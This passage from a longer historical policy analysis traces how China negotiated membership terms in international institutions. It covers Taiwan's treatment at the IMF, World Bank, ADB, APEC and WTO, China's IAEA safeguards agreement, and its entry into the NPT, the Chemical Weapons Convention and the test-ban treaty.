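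Beijing continued to make demands about Taiwan after joining. By January 1982, a Chinese director on the World Bank's board was writing to the Bank's managers about how reports and maps should treat Taiwan, according to the World Bank's *Country Files*. In 1980, the IMF's board agreed that 16 staff members with ROC passports could keep their jobs. Over the past decade, Chinese officials have reportedly pressed World Bank employees from Taiwan to obtain PRC passports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

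In return, Beijing had to supply economic data, as all IMF members must. The Fund had made Czechoslovakia leave in 1954 for failing to do so. When China asked for a larger loan in 1982, the Fund's managing director refused because the data did not show sufficient need.

The World Bank required a study of China's economy before it would lend. Thirty-two Bank staff worked on the first mission between October and December 1980, with background papers from 11 outside specialists (Bottelier, 2018, *China and the World Bank*). Their 1,000-page report went to the board before the first loan came up for approval in June 1981. Beijing took part in the research and in 1983 allowed the Bank to distribute the report without restriction. This was a substantial concession from a government that had kept such information from outsiders for three decades.

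Neither institution asked China for much more than information. Pachetti finds that the Bank accepted state ownership and went along with most of Beijing's economic choices, partly because the Bank badly needed a success. India, which had been entitled to 40 percent of the Bank's low-interest loans, lost part of that share to China, and by the end of the 1980s each country had 30 percent.

### Three bodies with room for both

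| Body | Beijing joined | Taiwan's position | Taiwan's name there |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank | 1980 | Removed | "Taiwan Province of China" (IMF data); "Taiwan, China" (World Bank data) |
| Asian Development Bank | 1986 | Already a member; stayed | "Taipei, China" |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 1991 | Joined at the same time | "Chinese Taipei" |
| WTO | December 2001 | Joined three weeks later | "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" |

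Beijing first demanded that the Asian Development Bank remove Taiwan, as the IMF had. It said there could not be "two Chinas" in the bank, according to *Asian Development Bank*, a British government briefing note written shortly before the PRC joined. But Taiwan had been a member since the bank was founded in 1966 and had no arrears or defaults that could justify expelling it. The US Congress had also passed resolutions calling for the United States to reduce or end its funding if the bank expelled Taiwan. Britain and many other members recognized Beijing and supported its application, but did not want to lose American money.

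After nearly four years, Beijing accepted less than it had asked for. It joined as a new member, and Taiwan kept its membership but could no longer use the name "Republic of China" or fly its flag at annual meetings. Taiwan had not agreed to its new name. It stayed away from the 1986 and 1987 meetings, returned under protest in 1988, and still objects.

At APEC, a forum for economic cooperation founded in 1989, Beijing's demands concerned the rank of Taiwan's representatives as well as the name Taiwan used. APEC calls its members "economies", and South Korea brokered an arrangement under which the PRC, Taiwan and Hong Kong all joined in November 1991. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei" and does not send its foreign minister to the ministerial meetings. When APEC began holding summits in 1993, Taiwan's president had to send an envoy rather than attend.

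In the trade system, Beijing's main condition was that China enter before Taiwan. Taiwan applied to the GATT in January 1990 as a customs territory, an area that runs its own external trade policy, as the GATT's rules allowed. In September 1992 the GATT's council agreed to start negotiations with Taiwan. The chairman's statement recorded a view that the council should examine the two applications independently but adopt China's terms of entry before Taiwan's. The WTO took over both applications and kept to this order. Its ministers approved China's entry on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day, although Taiwan had largely finished negotiating well before China did.

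The arrangement delayed Taiwan's entry into the WTO, but it gave Taiwan the ordinary rights of a member, including the right to negotiate terms with later applicants such as Uzbekistan.

### Inspections after expulsion

The IAEA removed Taiwan in 1971, 12 years before Beijing joined. Beijing got the sequence that the IMF had refused, in which Taiwan left first and Beijing decided later whether to join. But the agency kept inspecting Taiwan's reactors and nuclear material.

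They could do so because the inspections didn't depend on membership. *IAEA* (2025), by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, traces them to a 1955 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which gave American officials the right to inspect. A three-way agreement then transferred the inspections to the IAEA. In 1998 Taiwan accepted, through an exchange of letters, the wider inspection powers in the agency's model "additional protocol". The commission says that inspectors make routine and unannounced visits, and it has kept a liaison officer in Austria, where the agency is based, since 1995.

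Taiwan therefore has many of the duties of a member but no vote on the rules. The United States made Taiwan close a secret nuclear weapons program in 1988, and Beijing has good reason to tolerate this arrangement because ending the inspections would have made another attempt easier to hide. The method relied on an American agreement that already gave a third party the right to inspect, and not every technical body could find an equivalent.

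### What Resolution 2758 settles

Beijing now relies on the 1971 resolution to keep Taiwan out of UN bodies. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in September 2025, argues that the PRC replaced the ROC in 1949 as the government of the same country with the same territory, so whoever represents China also represents Taiwan. It says the resolution did not have to name Taiwan because the UN accepts only representatives of sovereign states and Taiwan is not one. It also cites opinions by UN lawyers that Taiwan is a province "with no separate status".

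The opposing view is that the resolution decided who occupies China's seat and left Taiwan's status open. *Resolution 2758 and the Fallacy of Beijing's UN "One-China Principle"*, a 2021 article from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the resolution mentions neither Taiwan nor the extent of China's territory. It also cites Zhou Enlai's admission to Kissinger that the island's status would remain undecided. In the institute's view, Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, went beyond the resolution in 2007 when he described Taiwan as part of the PRC "for all purposes".

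The wording supports Beijing on representation, since "only legitimate representatives" excludes a second Chinese delegation. But it does not say that Taiwan belongs to China. That conclusion also requires the premise that China's territory passed undivided to the PRC in 1949. The position paper comes close to conceding this when it calls the one-China principle the "premise and foundation" of the resolution. Many of the governments that voted for the text may well have shared the premise, as the ministry says, but the Assembly did not vote on it.

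The institute also overreaches when it suggests that the expulsion of "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" could not apply to Taiwan's elected governments. The phrase was an insulting name for the delegation that held China's seat, and a change of leader in Taipei would not bring that seat back. The resolution does not mention Taiwan, but that omission does not give Taiwan a right to its own seat, and China could veto its admission as a new state.

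UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 has been less of a barrier to Taiwan outside the UN. In 1992 the GATT chairman cited it as expressing the view that there is only one China, and in the same statement opened negotiations with Taiwan.

### Why some bodies could compromise

Membership rules explain much of this. A body that admits "economies" or customs territories can include Taiwan without anyone having to say whether it is a state. Beijing can regard Taiwan as a part of China with its own trade policy, and Taipei can take part without agreeing. In an organization of sovereign states, giving Taiwan a seat would imply that it is a state.

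The rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The IMF's charter speaks of "countries" and does not require UN membership. Kosovo, for example, has belonged since 2009 without a UN seat. But the ROC held the IMF seat for all of China, so Beijing could enter only by replacing it. Early in 1972 the ROC considered withdrawing and reapplying for the smaller territory it governed, which might have made room for two members. It dropped the idea, and according to the Fund's history, both the governors and Beijing were unlikely to have agreed. At the Asian Development Bank, the PRC could join without taking over Taiwan's membership. Members there did not have to be sovereign, since Hong Kong already belonged while it was a British colony.

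How hard other members would fight for Taiwan also mattered. In 1980 the United States used its influence at the IMF to get Taipei some gold, but on membership it expressed only a wish for "some form of association". The threat to the development bank's funding was much more serious, and Beijing retreated.

Beijing's later conduct in UN agencies doesn't fit very well with the idea that it simply became more flexible during the 1980s. It let Taiwan attend the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when relations with Taipei were good, and then blocked it after Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Taiwan's observer status depended on Beijing's continuing consent, unlike its full membership of the WTO.

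American law now makes a similar distinction. A 2019 act instructs US representatives to support membership or observer status for Taiwan in organizations that do not require statehood, and a 2025 law supports its admission to the IMF if it wants to join. The founders of an AI body would have to write their membership clause before Beijing applied. Taiwan's role in making AI chips would give them a reason to admit economies as well as states.

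## What inspection did China accept when it joined the IAEA?

China did not have to admit any inspectors when it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency on 1 January 1984. It has been on the agency's Board of Governors since that year. It accepted inspections later, under a separate agreement that lets China decide which plants the agency may choose to inspect.

### Why China waited

The IAEA removed Taiwan in 1971, but Beijing did not join for another 12 years, probably because it saw little to gain. The agency mainly helped countries with civilian nuclear technology, and China's nuclear industry, which dated from the 1950s, did not yet include a power station. The IAEA also carried out the inspections required by the NPT, a treaty Beijing had opposed since the 1960s as unfair to developing countries.

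In October 1983 China's delegate, Wang Shu, explained his country's plans for nuclear power to the IAEA's General Conference, according to the agency's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984). China wanted to quadruple its industrial and agricultural output. It had plenty of coal and hydroelectric power, but not near the coast, where shortages were holding back industry. It was therefore preparing to build its first nuclear plants in the east and south. Wang said China would rely largely on itself but hoped to cooperate widely with other countries and expected to benefit from the agency's help.

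*China: Nuclear Export Policies and Practices Since 1 January 1984*, a declassified US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) assessment from December 1985, says China began exporting nuclear materials in 1981, mainly to earn hard currency. Some sales were unsafeguarded, meaning the buyer did not have to accept IAEA inspection of what it bought, and these drew sharp criticism. The CIA thought Beijing joined the IAEA to limit that criticism and improve its chances of getting American nuclear technology.

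This is an outsider's reading of Beijing's motives, and the analysts called their information on China's nuclear activities "fragmentary and often contradictory". But the timing fits it, and Wang's speech also emphasized foreign cooperation.

If the CIA was right, joining let China answer its critics while conceding little. The CIA noted that the IAEA's statute requires safeguards only on projects the IAEA sponsors. For other exports, the supplier and customer agree on the conditions. China made further unsafeguarded deliveries in 1984, apparently under contracts it had signed before joining, though the CIA knew of none in 1985.

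### Admission by acclamation

China applied on 5 September 1983, according to the IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983), a memorandum submitted by Romania. In a two-sentence letter, which the IAEA reproduced for its members, the foreign minister promised that China would abide by the statute, carry out the obligations of membership and act in accordance with the UN Charter. This was almost word for word what the board must verify under the statute. The board found China "able and willing" on 6 October, and the General Conference admitted it by acclamation five days later.

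Ten delegates spoke in favor of China's membership, and none of them asked China to open a plant to inspection or sign the NPT. The American delegate said that every country with a significant nuclear program would now be a member. Japan and the Soviet Union hoped China would strengthen the effort against proliferation. Nigeria, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77, expected China to be an ally.

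Wang then said that joining did not change China's position on the NPT, which it still considered discriminatory. In its nuclear trade, China would "take account of" the statute's provisions on safeguards, a weaker promise than applying them. It could accept "necessary but appropriate" new controls if members adopted them by consensus, but not attempts to widen controls "arbitrarily and unilaterally". Wang also wanted the agency to put its inspections in Taiwan on a non-governmental footing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Atomic energy agency votes to admit China* (1983) reported that he had avoided saying whether China would open its reactors to inspectors.

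### The seat for advanced nuclear states

The Board of Governors runs the agency between the yearly conferences. It proposes the budget and decides what to do when a country appears to have broken its safeguards agreement.

Article VI of the IAEA statute, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out two ways for countries to join the board. The General Conference elects 22 members by region for two years, and they cannot be re-elected in the same category for the following term. The outgoing board also designates the ten countries it judges "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", taking into account their output of raw nuclear materials, chiefly uranium and thorium. If a region has none of the ten, the board adds the most advanced country there. Designated members serve for one year, but the board can designate them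 again every year, so a leading nuclear state can in practice stay indefinitely.

The test suited China, which by Wang's account could already do everything from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. A country could pass it without belonging to the NPT or accepting inspections. The seat carries less power than the one China had taken over on the UN Security Council, because each governor has one vote, most decisions need only a simple majority and nobody has a veto.

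Before China joined, the statute provided for nine "most advanced" members on the board. On 6 June 1984 the board unanimously recommended adding a tenth. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984) lists 21 sponsors, including China itself, the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan. VCDNP (2026), a history of the board from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, calls this "a quiet amendment" and ties it to "the seat for China". At the time, members were in a long dispute over how to enlarge the rest of the board. Presumably the tenth seat was easy to agree on because it gave China a place without permanently taking one from another country.

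The General Conference approved the change in September 1984, but it came into force only on 28 December 1989, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990). China joined the board without having to wait for the change to take effect. The IAEA factsheet *China, People's Republic of* gives its time on the board as "since 1984 always". China therefore sat on the board for about five years before any safeguards agreement applied to its own plants.

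### How the voluntary-offer agreement works

Voluntary offers grew out of an argument during the drafting of the NPT. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that only countries like them would have to accept inspection of their civilian industry, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States responded by offering to open its own civilian plants to inspection, under an agreement that took effect in 1980. Britain and France also accepted inspections, and the Soviet Union had its first in August 1985.

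That left China as the only one of the five acknowledged nuclear powers that had offered nothing. On 24 September 1985 its delegate Zhou Ping surprised the General Conference by announcing that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations under IAEA safeguards at an appropriate time". He did not say which ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China and the IAEA signed an agreement on 20 September 1988, and it entered into force on 18 September 1989.

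The text, published in French as the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), sets out the following procedure:

1. China gives the agency a list of civilian nuclear facilities. It decides which to include and can add or remove facilities when it sees fit.
2. The agency selects facilities from the list and notifies China. Nuclear material is under safeguards only in the selected ones.
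3. China supplies design information for each selected facility and reports all the nuclear material there, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agency made its choice. The two sides try to agree on detailed arrangements within 90 days, but inspectors can begin without them.
4. Inspectors compare China's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and use surveillance equipment. China must consent to each inspector. If it keeps refusing and this hampers inspections, the agency's director general takes the matter to the board.
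5. China can withdraw material from safeguards, or take a selected facility off the list, by notifying the agency. It must give notice in advance except in "exceptional circumstances".

The last step limits what the inspectors can establish. Suppose they have measured 500 kilograms of enriched uranium at a selected plant, and China gives notice that it is withdrawing 100. The agency removes those 100 kilograms from its inventory and stops tracking them, and China does not have to say what they are for. If the agency could not account for 100 kilograms and had received no notice, the board could call on China to correct the problem. If China did not do so in a reasonable time, the board could report it under the statute's procedure for violations.

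Some withdrawals would conflict with China's other commitments. A supplier may sell China nuclear material on condition that it stays under IAEA safeguards. China can then ask the agency to apply those safeguards under this agreement, either to the imported material or to other material of the same quantity and composition. From then on, the amount under safeguards must at least match what the supplier's terms require. If China or the agency ends the agreement, the agency can continue these inspections at China's request.

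This clause had an obvious use, because in July 1985, two months before the offer, China had agreed to IAEA inspection of all equipment it imported from Japan. The CIA noted that China had never before accepted such inspections in an agreement with a major supplier. So foreign sellers may have done more than the agency's members to bring inspectors into China. China may also have made the offer because it was embarrassed to be the only nuclear power without one.

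The agreement does not cover nuclear weapons, the military plants that make material for them, any civilian plant that China leaves off its list, or mining and ore processing. After consultations, either side can end the agreement with six months' notice if it believes the agreement can no longer serve its purpose.

### What a country without nuclear weapons accepts

An NPT member without nuclear weapons must accept "full-scope" safeguards rather than draw up its own list of what they cover. The model agreement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists applies these safeguards to all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the country's territory or under its control anywhere. The country must declare this material, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover it.

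| | China's voluntary-offer agreement | Full-scope agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where safeguards apply | Facilities that China lists and the agency selects | All peaceful nuclear activities |
| What inspectors look for | Removal of material from selected facilities without notice | Diversion of material to nuclear explosives |
| Moving material to weapons use | Possible after notice, unless other commitments forbid it | Forbidden |
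| Additional Protocol, if the country signs one | Measures that China chooses to accept | Every measure in the model |

The accounting in both involves similar records, reports and measurements. But the preamble to China's agreement says that its aim is "necessarily" different from that of an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Inspections in Japan can help show that it is not making a bomb, whereas civilian inspections in China cannot, because China already has nuclear weapons. Inspections in China can reassure suppliers and give the agency practice with new kinds of plant. They also mean that civilian operators in a nuclear-weapon state bear at least some of the burden that their foreign competitors bear.

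### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, a supplement to existing safeguards agreements designed to help it find undeclared nuclear work. A country that signs must report more, including on activities that involve no nuclear material. It must also allow "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places they don't routinely inspect, often at short notice. Countries with full-scope safeguards do not have to sign a protocol, but any they sign must contain "all of the measures" in the model, according to Veritas' *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*.

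Nuclear-weapon states can choose which measures in the IAEA's Additional Protocol to accept. China signed its protocol on 31 December 1998, which took effect on 28 March 2002. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force.

China's protocol was also one of the weakest. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website that publishes assessments of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation, it covers the supply of information and the protection of classified information but leaves out complementary access, which would allow additional visits by inspectors. Russia's does the same. The British, French and American protocols allow these visits, although the American one excludes anything that touches on national security. The Chinese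 protocol therefore gives the agency more information about China's nuclear activities but no new right to inspect them.

In November 1991, before it joined the NPT, China volunteered to tell the IAEA about its future exports and imports of nuclear material, according to the agency's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991).

### What China offers now

China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, according to the ministry's April 2026 report. They include a uranium enrichment plant, a plant that makes nuclear fuel, research reactors, and pressurized-water, heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors.

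China has offered 30 facilities for inspection, but the agency may be inspecting far fewer. The ministry does not say how many the agency has selected and mentions only one, a demonstration plant for the gas-cooled reactor, where the two sides worked out a safeguards method for a new type of commercial reactor. The enrichment plant would be a more sensitive choice, since the same technology can produce uranium for weapons. The agency also has to decide where to spend its money, so a facility may go unselected even if China is willing to have it inspected. Under the 1988 agreement, the cost of safeguards should not exceed what the agreement's limited aim requires.

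The agency's yearly conclusions are correspondingly narrow. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports the agency's finding for that year that nuclear material in the "selected facilities" of the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. In an earlier statement quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency added that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia, Britain or the United States. China's absence from that list suggests that it did withdraw material in the year the statement covered. This would have been within its rights and could have been ordinary, since fuel sent from a selected enrichment plant to a power reactor the agency has not selected would count as a withdrawal.

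### What each side got

China got a very good deal. In return for the general duties of membership, it gained the agency's technical help, better standing with foreign suppliers and a lasting seat on the Board of Governors, which judges other countries' compliance. The inspection it accepted afterward was limited, and China could reduce it further or end it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now says that in 1985 the government volunteered "its civilian nuclear facilities" for safeguards. That overstates the concession, because Zhou Ping had offered only some of them.

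The other members let China choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, as each of the other four nuclear powers did. France, like China, was still outside the NPT in 1983, so demanding full-scope safeguards from China alone would have been hard to justify. China had also managed without the agency for 26 years and could have continued to, while the members badly wanted the last nuclear power to join.

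Still, the members probably could have got somewhat more from China. The board might have asked for a voluntary offer of inspection before designating China as one of its most advanced members, since the Americans had already set the precedent and Beijing wanted foreign technology. The statute did not require such an offer, and there is no sign in the record of the admission debate that anyone suggested one. Once China had the seat, the members had little left to trade for inspection, so the pressure had to come from countries with reactors to sell.

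Many countries without nuclear weapons object to the whole arrangement. In 2023, the non-aligned countries were still calling for all five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. China made much the same complaint about the NPT in 1983, when Wang told the conference that the treaty was discriminatory. China's own safeguards agreement later gave it the favored treatment of a nuclear-weapon state, three and a half years before it joined the treaty.

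## Why did China sign the arms-control treaties of the 1990s?

The inspections China accepted in 1988 did not limit its weapons. Between 1992 and 1996 it went further, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and signing the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Gill and Medeiros write in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China had "lambasted" all three for years.

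China had no say in the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which dated from 1968. In the chemical weapons talks, it was one of several dozen governments. In the test-ban talks, it was one of the five nuclear powers that the other governments most wanted to bind, so it could hold out for changes. The test ban is the most useful of the three treaties for judging China's motives because it was the one China's military liked least.

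### Joining the NPT on terms set in 1968

China had long called the NPT discriminatory for letting only five countries keep nuclear weapons, even though China was one of the five. The drafters had chosen a cut-off date that included China, presumably because it would never have joined a treaty that required it to disarm.

By the mid-1980s, according to Medeiros (2002), Chinese officials had noticed the irony of staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when China's existing promises about nuclear exports largely matched the treaty's. His thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, draws partly on interviews in Beijing. Membership looked "cost-free", and the obstacle was ideological. An internal debate about joining began in late 1987 or early 1988.

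Medeiros finds several reasons why China decided to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers had begun to cut their arsenals, which mattered especially to the Chinese military. Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia had all joined during the 1980s, so it was harder to call the treaty unjust to the developing world. Some Chinese analysts hoped it would help keep Japan and Taiwan from building bombs. The nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and the United States would not carry out a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement unless China joined. The immediate cause was that China's leaders wanted to end the country's isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. They committed to joining in 1991, and China acceded in March 1992. France had announced in early 1991 that it would join, but Medeiros thinks this affected only the timing of China's decision.

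As a nuclear-weapon state, China had to promise three things: not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, to export nuclear material to them only under IAEA safeguards, and to pursue disarmament talks with no deadline. The first promise would have restricted China more ten years earlier, because by 1992 it had already given Pakistan the help that mattered most. Medeiros writes that China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, and that Pakistan probably had its first device by 1989.

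Staying outside the treaty was also causing China more diplomatic trouble. In early 1991 American satellite images showed a reactor that China had been building in the Algerian desert for three years, with no IAEA safeguards. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the contract dated from February 1983, before China joined the agency. Chinese officials had given an American envoy a copy of the contract in 1988, but the envoy's office had not passed it on. This did little to help China in Washington, where Congress was debating its trade status and Senator Joseph Biden said China was becoming "a rogue elephant among the community of nations". Algeria agreed to inspections two days after the Foreign Ministry's statement. China was already considering the NPT before the affair, but the affair may have strengthened the case for joining.

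### Chemical weapons: inspections and Japan's leftovers

The Chemical Weapons Convention was negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that China had joined in 1980. The hardest issue was "challenge" inspection, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks, describes how positions on inspections shifted. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, apparently expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. In 1988 the Soviet Union said it would agree. American intelligence agencies and chemical companies then thought harder about foreign inspectors visiting their own sites, and in July 1991 the United States proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave it guarded approval, while Canada, France, Germany and the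 Netherlands opposed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules were stronger than China wanted. Australia and Britain put together a compromise that kept short-notice "challenge" inspections but allowed "managed access", which lets the inspected country shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A country in China's position can therefore limit what inspectors see but can rarely keep them out. The risk of facing a challenge inspection was small at first. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* criticized the United States for not requesting any in the treaty's first four years.

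China did better on the chemical munitions that Japan's army had left in China in 1945, which it wanted Japan to remove at Japan's expense. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to destroy any chemical weapons it abandoned on another member's territory, and the verification annex requires it to supply the money, experts and equipment. Japan ratified in 1995, but it owed this duty only to other members, so China had to ratify too before it could hold Japan to it.

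There were other reasons to ratify early. The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, and countries that missed the date would have no part in setting up the new organization or filling its first posts. Johnson says the Clinton administration used this argument to overcome opposition in the US Senate. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which was a serious matter for China because its chemical industry is central to its economy, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. China deposited its ratification in April 1997, the same month that the US Senate approved the convention and it took effect. China may have been waiting for the United States, but the deadline they shared could also explain the timing.

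China seems to have given up little militarily by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. By early 2001, only the United States, Russia, India and South Korea had declared chemical weapons stockpiles, according to the Arms Control Association, so by its own account China had no chemical arsenal to destroy.

### What China wanted from the test ban

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in January 1994. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary by Stanford's CISAC of a report by a member of the Chinese delegation, calls them the first major disarmament talks in which China took part from beginning to end and had great influence as a nuclear power.

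All the nuclear powers tried to protect their own programs. France and Britain wanted to keep the right to conduct safety tests "in exceptional circumstances", according to the Acronym Institute, which reported on the talks as they happened. China officially wanted no exemption for small weapons tests, but it reportedly said that if the treaty had to allow tests below some threshold, it would prefer one in the hundreds of tons of explosive force (Acronym Institute). That preference would make sense if very small experiments were useful mainly to laboratories with better equipment and more data than China's. In August 1995 France and the United States both accepted a ban with no threshold, which settled the issue in China's favor.

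| Issue | What China asked for | What the treaty says |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Permission for nuclear-weapon states, under monitoring | Banned unless the members later agree by consensus |
| Evidence for an inspection request | Only data from the treaty's own monitoring system | National intelligence as well, if consistent with international law |
| Votes needed to authorize an inspection | 34 of 51 | 30 of 51 |
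| Delay before inspectors arrive | Up to three days of consultation and three weeks of preparation | No more than a week |
| Entry into force | Ratification by every state able to test | Ratification by 44 named states, including all of these |
| Promises about the use of nuclear weapons | A separate article | No such article |

China wanted the test ban to exempt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried such explosions and given up because of the environmental damage and meager economic benefits. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not abandon the technology forever. But a device for such an explosion is essentially a bomb. Even Pakistan, a close friend of China, opposed the exemption, because India had described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful. India then proposed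 extending the exemption to any member that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, which would have covered India.

At first most delegates thought China was holding the demand in reserve to trade for something it cared about more. Johnson records that they began to doubt this as Beijing kept defending the demand almost alone. Iran gave China some help in February 1996 by proposing to allow such explosions in exceptional cases if four fifths of the members agreed. Several delegations were tempted, since nobody expected a request to succeed. The proposal lost support after campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could justify new research by saying they were preparing a request.

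On 6 June 1996 Sha accepted "a temporary ban" on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada, which had opposed any exemption, helped China draft a clause that would allow the ban to be lifted. Any member may ask a review conference, normally held every ten years, to consider permitting such explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, the members must then amend the treaty, again by consensus. A single opponent can block either step, so China had almost no chance of using the clause.

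The United States wanted treaty members to be able to request an inspection based on any information, including what their own satellites and agencies had gathered. China and Pakistan both said that false American intelligence had harmed them, and Sha accused Washington of giving itself a mandate as a "world police". China also objected, as did many developing countries, that only a few governments could afford such systems and that they could choose when to use them. In September 1995 China said it would not accept inspections triggered by national intelligence.

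The Americans replied that the Senate would never approve the treaty unless it allowed the use of intelligence. China lost the argument, but the talks' Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, softened the defeat with some wording. He admitted intelligence on condition that it was consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law", a phrase that delegates took to exclude espionage, and he put on record that verification would respect members' sovereignty.

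China had more success with the rule for authorizing inspections. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes. China wanted two thirds, or 34, because it feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it. Sha said China could not sign the draft as it stood and insisted on settling the matter directly with the Americans. Johnson reports that the United States gave way because it did not want China to follow India out of the treaty. The two countries agreed on 30 votes, halfway between the draft and China's demand.

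An abstention counts the same as a vote against, so to block an inspection under the treaty, China needs 22 members, itself included, to withhold their support. It would have needed 26 under a simple majority and 18 under its own proposal. The treaty requires members to vote to approve an inspection, whereas the chemical convention requires them to vote to stop one. The higher voting threshold was the only substantive change anyone obtained to the chairman's text of 28 June.

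**Entry into force.** China, Russia and Britain said it was non-negotiable that the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty bind all five nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. India objected that nobody could make its ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect without its consent. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that governments which insisted on including India did not want the treaty to take effect. They kept insisting, and India then blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When the treaty opened for signature two weeks later, China signed immediately after the United States.

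### Six tests in 25 months

China kept testing nuclear weapons while it negotiated. It conducted 45 tests between October 1964 and July 1996, or about 1.4 a year. Gill and Medeiros count six of these in the last 25 months, which is twice that pace, and note that China had never before tested twice a year for three years running. It also tested in July or August for the first time. Most earlier tests were in May and June or in September and October, so the laboratories were probably in a hurry.

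The diplomats had some influence on when China tested. In May 1995 the members of the NPT met in New York to decide whether to make it permanent. China's military had planned a test for early May, and Johnson reports a claim that diplomats from the other nuclear powers persuaded Beijing to wait. On 11 May the members made the treaty permanent and called on the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing. China carried out the test on 15 May.

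Japan suspended its grant aid in protest, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near China's test site at Lop Nor, complained about fallout and other environmental damage. In December China opposed a UN resolution that urged a halt to testing. After France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons.

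In early June 1996 Beijing announced that it would stop after one more nuclear test, and the same week it dropped its main objection on peaceful explosions. Gill and Medeiros suspect that China's opening demands had served partly to slow the talks until its tests were done. The timing fits their suspicion about the demand on peaceful explosions. But China kept fighting over the inspection vote well after the June announcement and won a concession, so that demand was probably sincere.

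China conducted its last nuclear test in July. When the government announced its moratorium, it said it was responding in part to the appeal of "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". It also paid an unusually long tribute to the workers, scientists and soldiers who had built China's bombs, which suggests that it needed to persuade some people at home.

### Signed but not ratified

China had still not ratified the test ban in October 2025, according to RNA Media's *1996 Moratorium* (2025). The usual explanation is that it is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A commentator in China Daily (2014) blamed American behavior for the delay and firmly believed that China would follow if Washington ratified. This was a personal opinion in a state-owned newspaper, not a government commitment.

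The rule on entry into force gives China another reason to wait. If it ratified alone, the treaty would not take effect, because the United States, India, Pakistan and several others on the list would not have ratified it. China would get no inspection rights in India and would lose whatever leverage its own ratification might bring. It would also find it more awkward to resume testing if the Americans did.

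China loses little by waiting. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, so the rules that China argued over for more than two years have never applied to it. The monitoring stations and the preparatory organization exist anyway, and China has belonged to that organization since 1996. By 1998 American and Chinese specialists were rehearsing inspections together, according to *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski 1998), which was presented at a seminar in Shanghai.

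The signature still had an effect. China announced no further explosions, although American officials have voiced suspicions about later activity at Lop Nor.

### Image, pressure, cost and expertise

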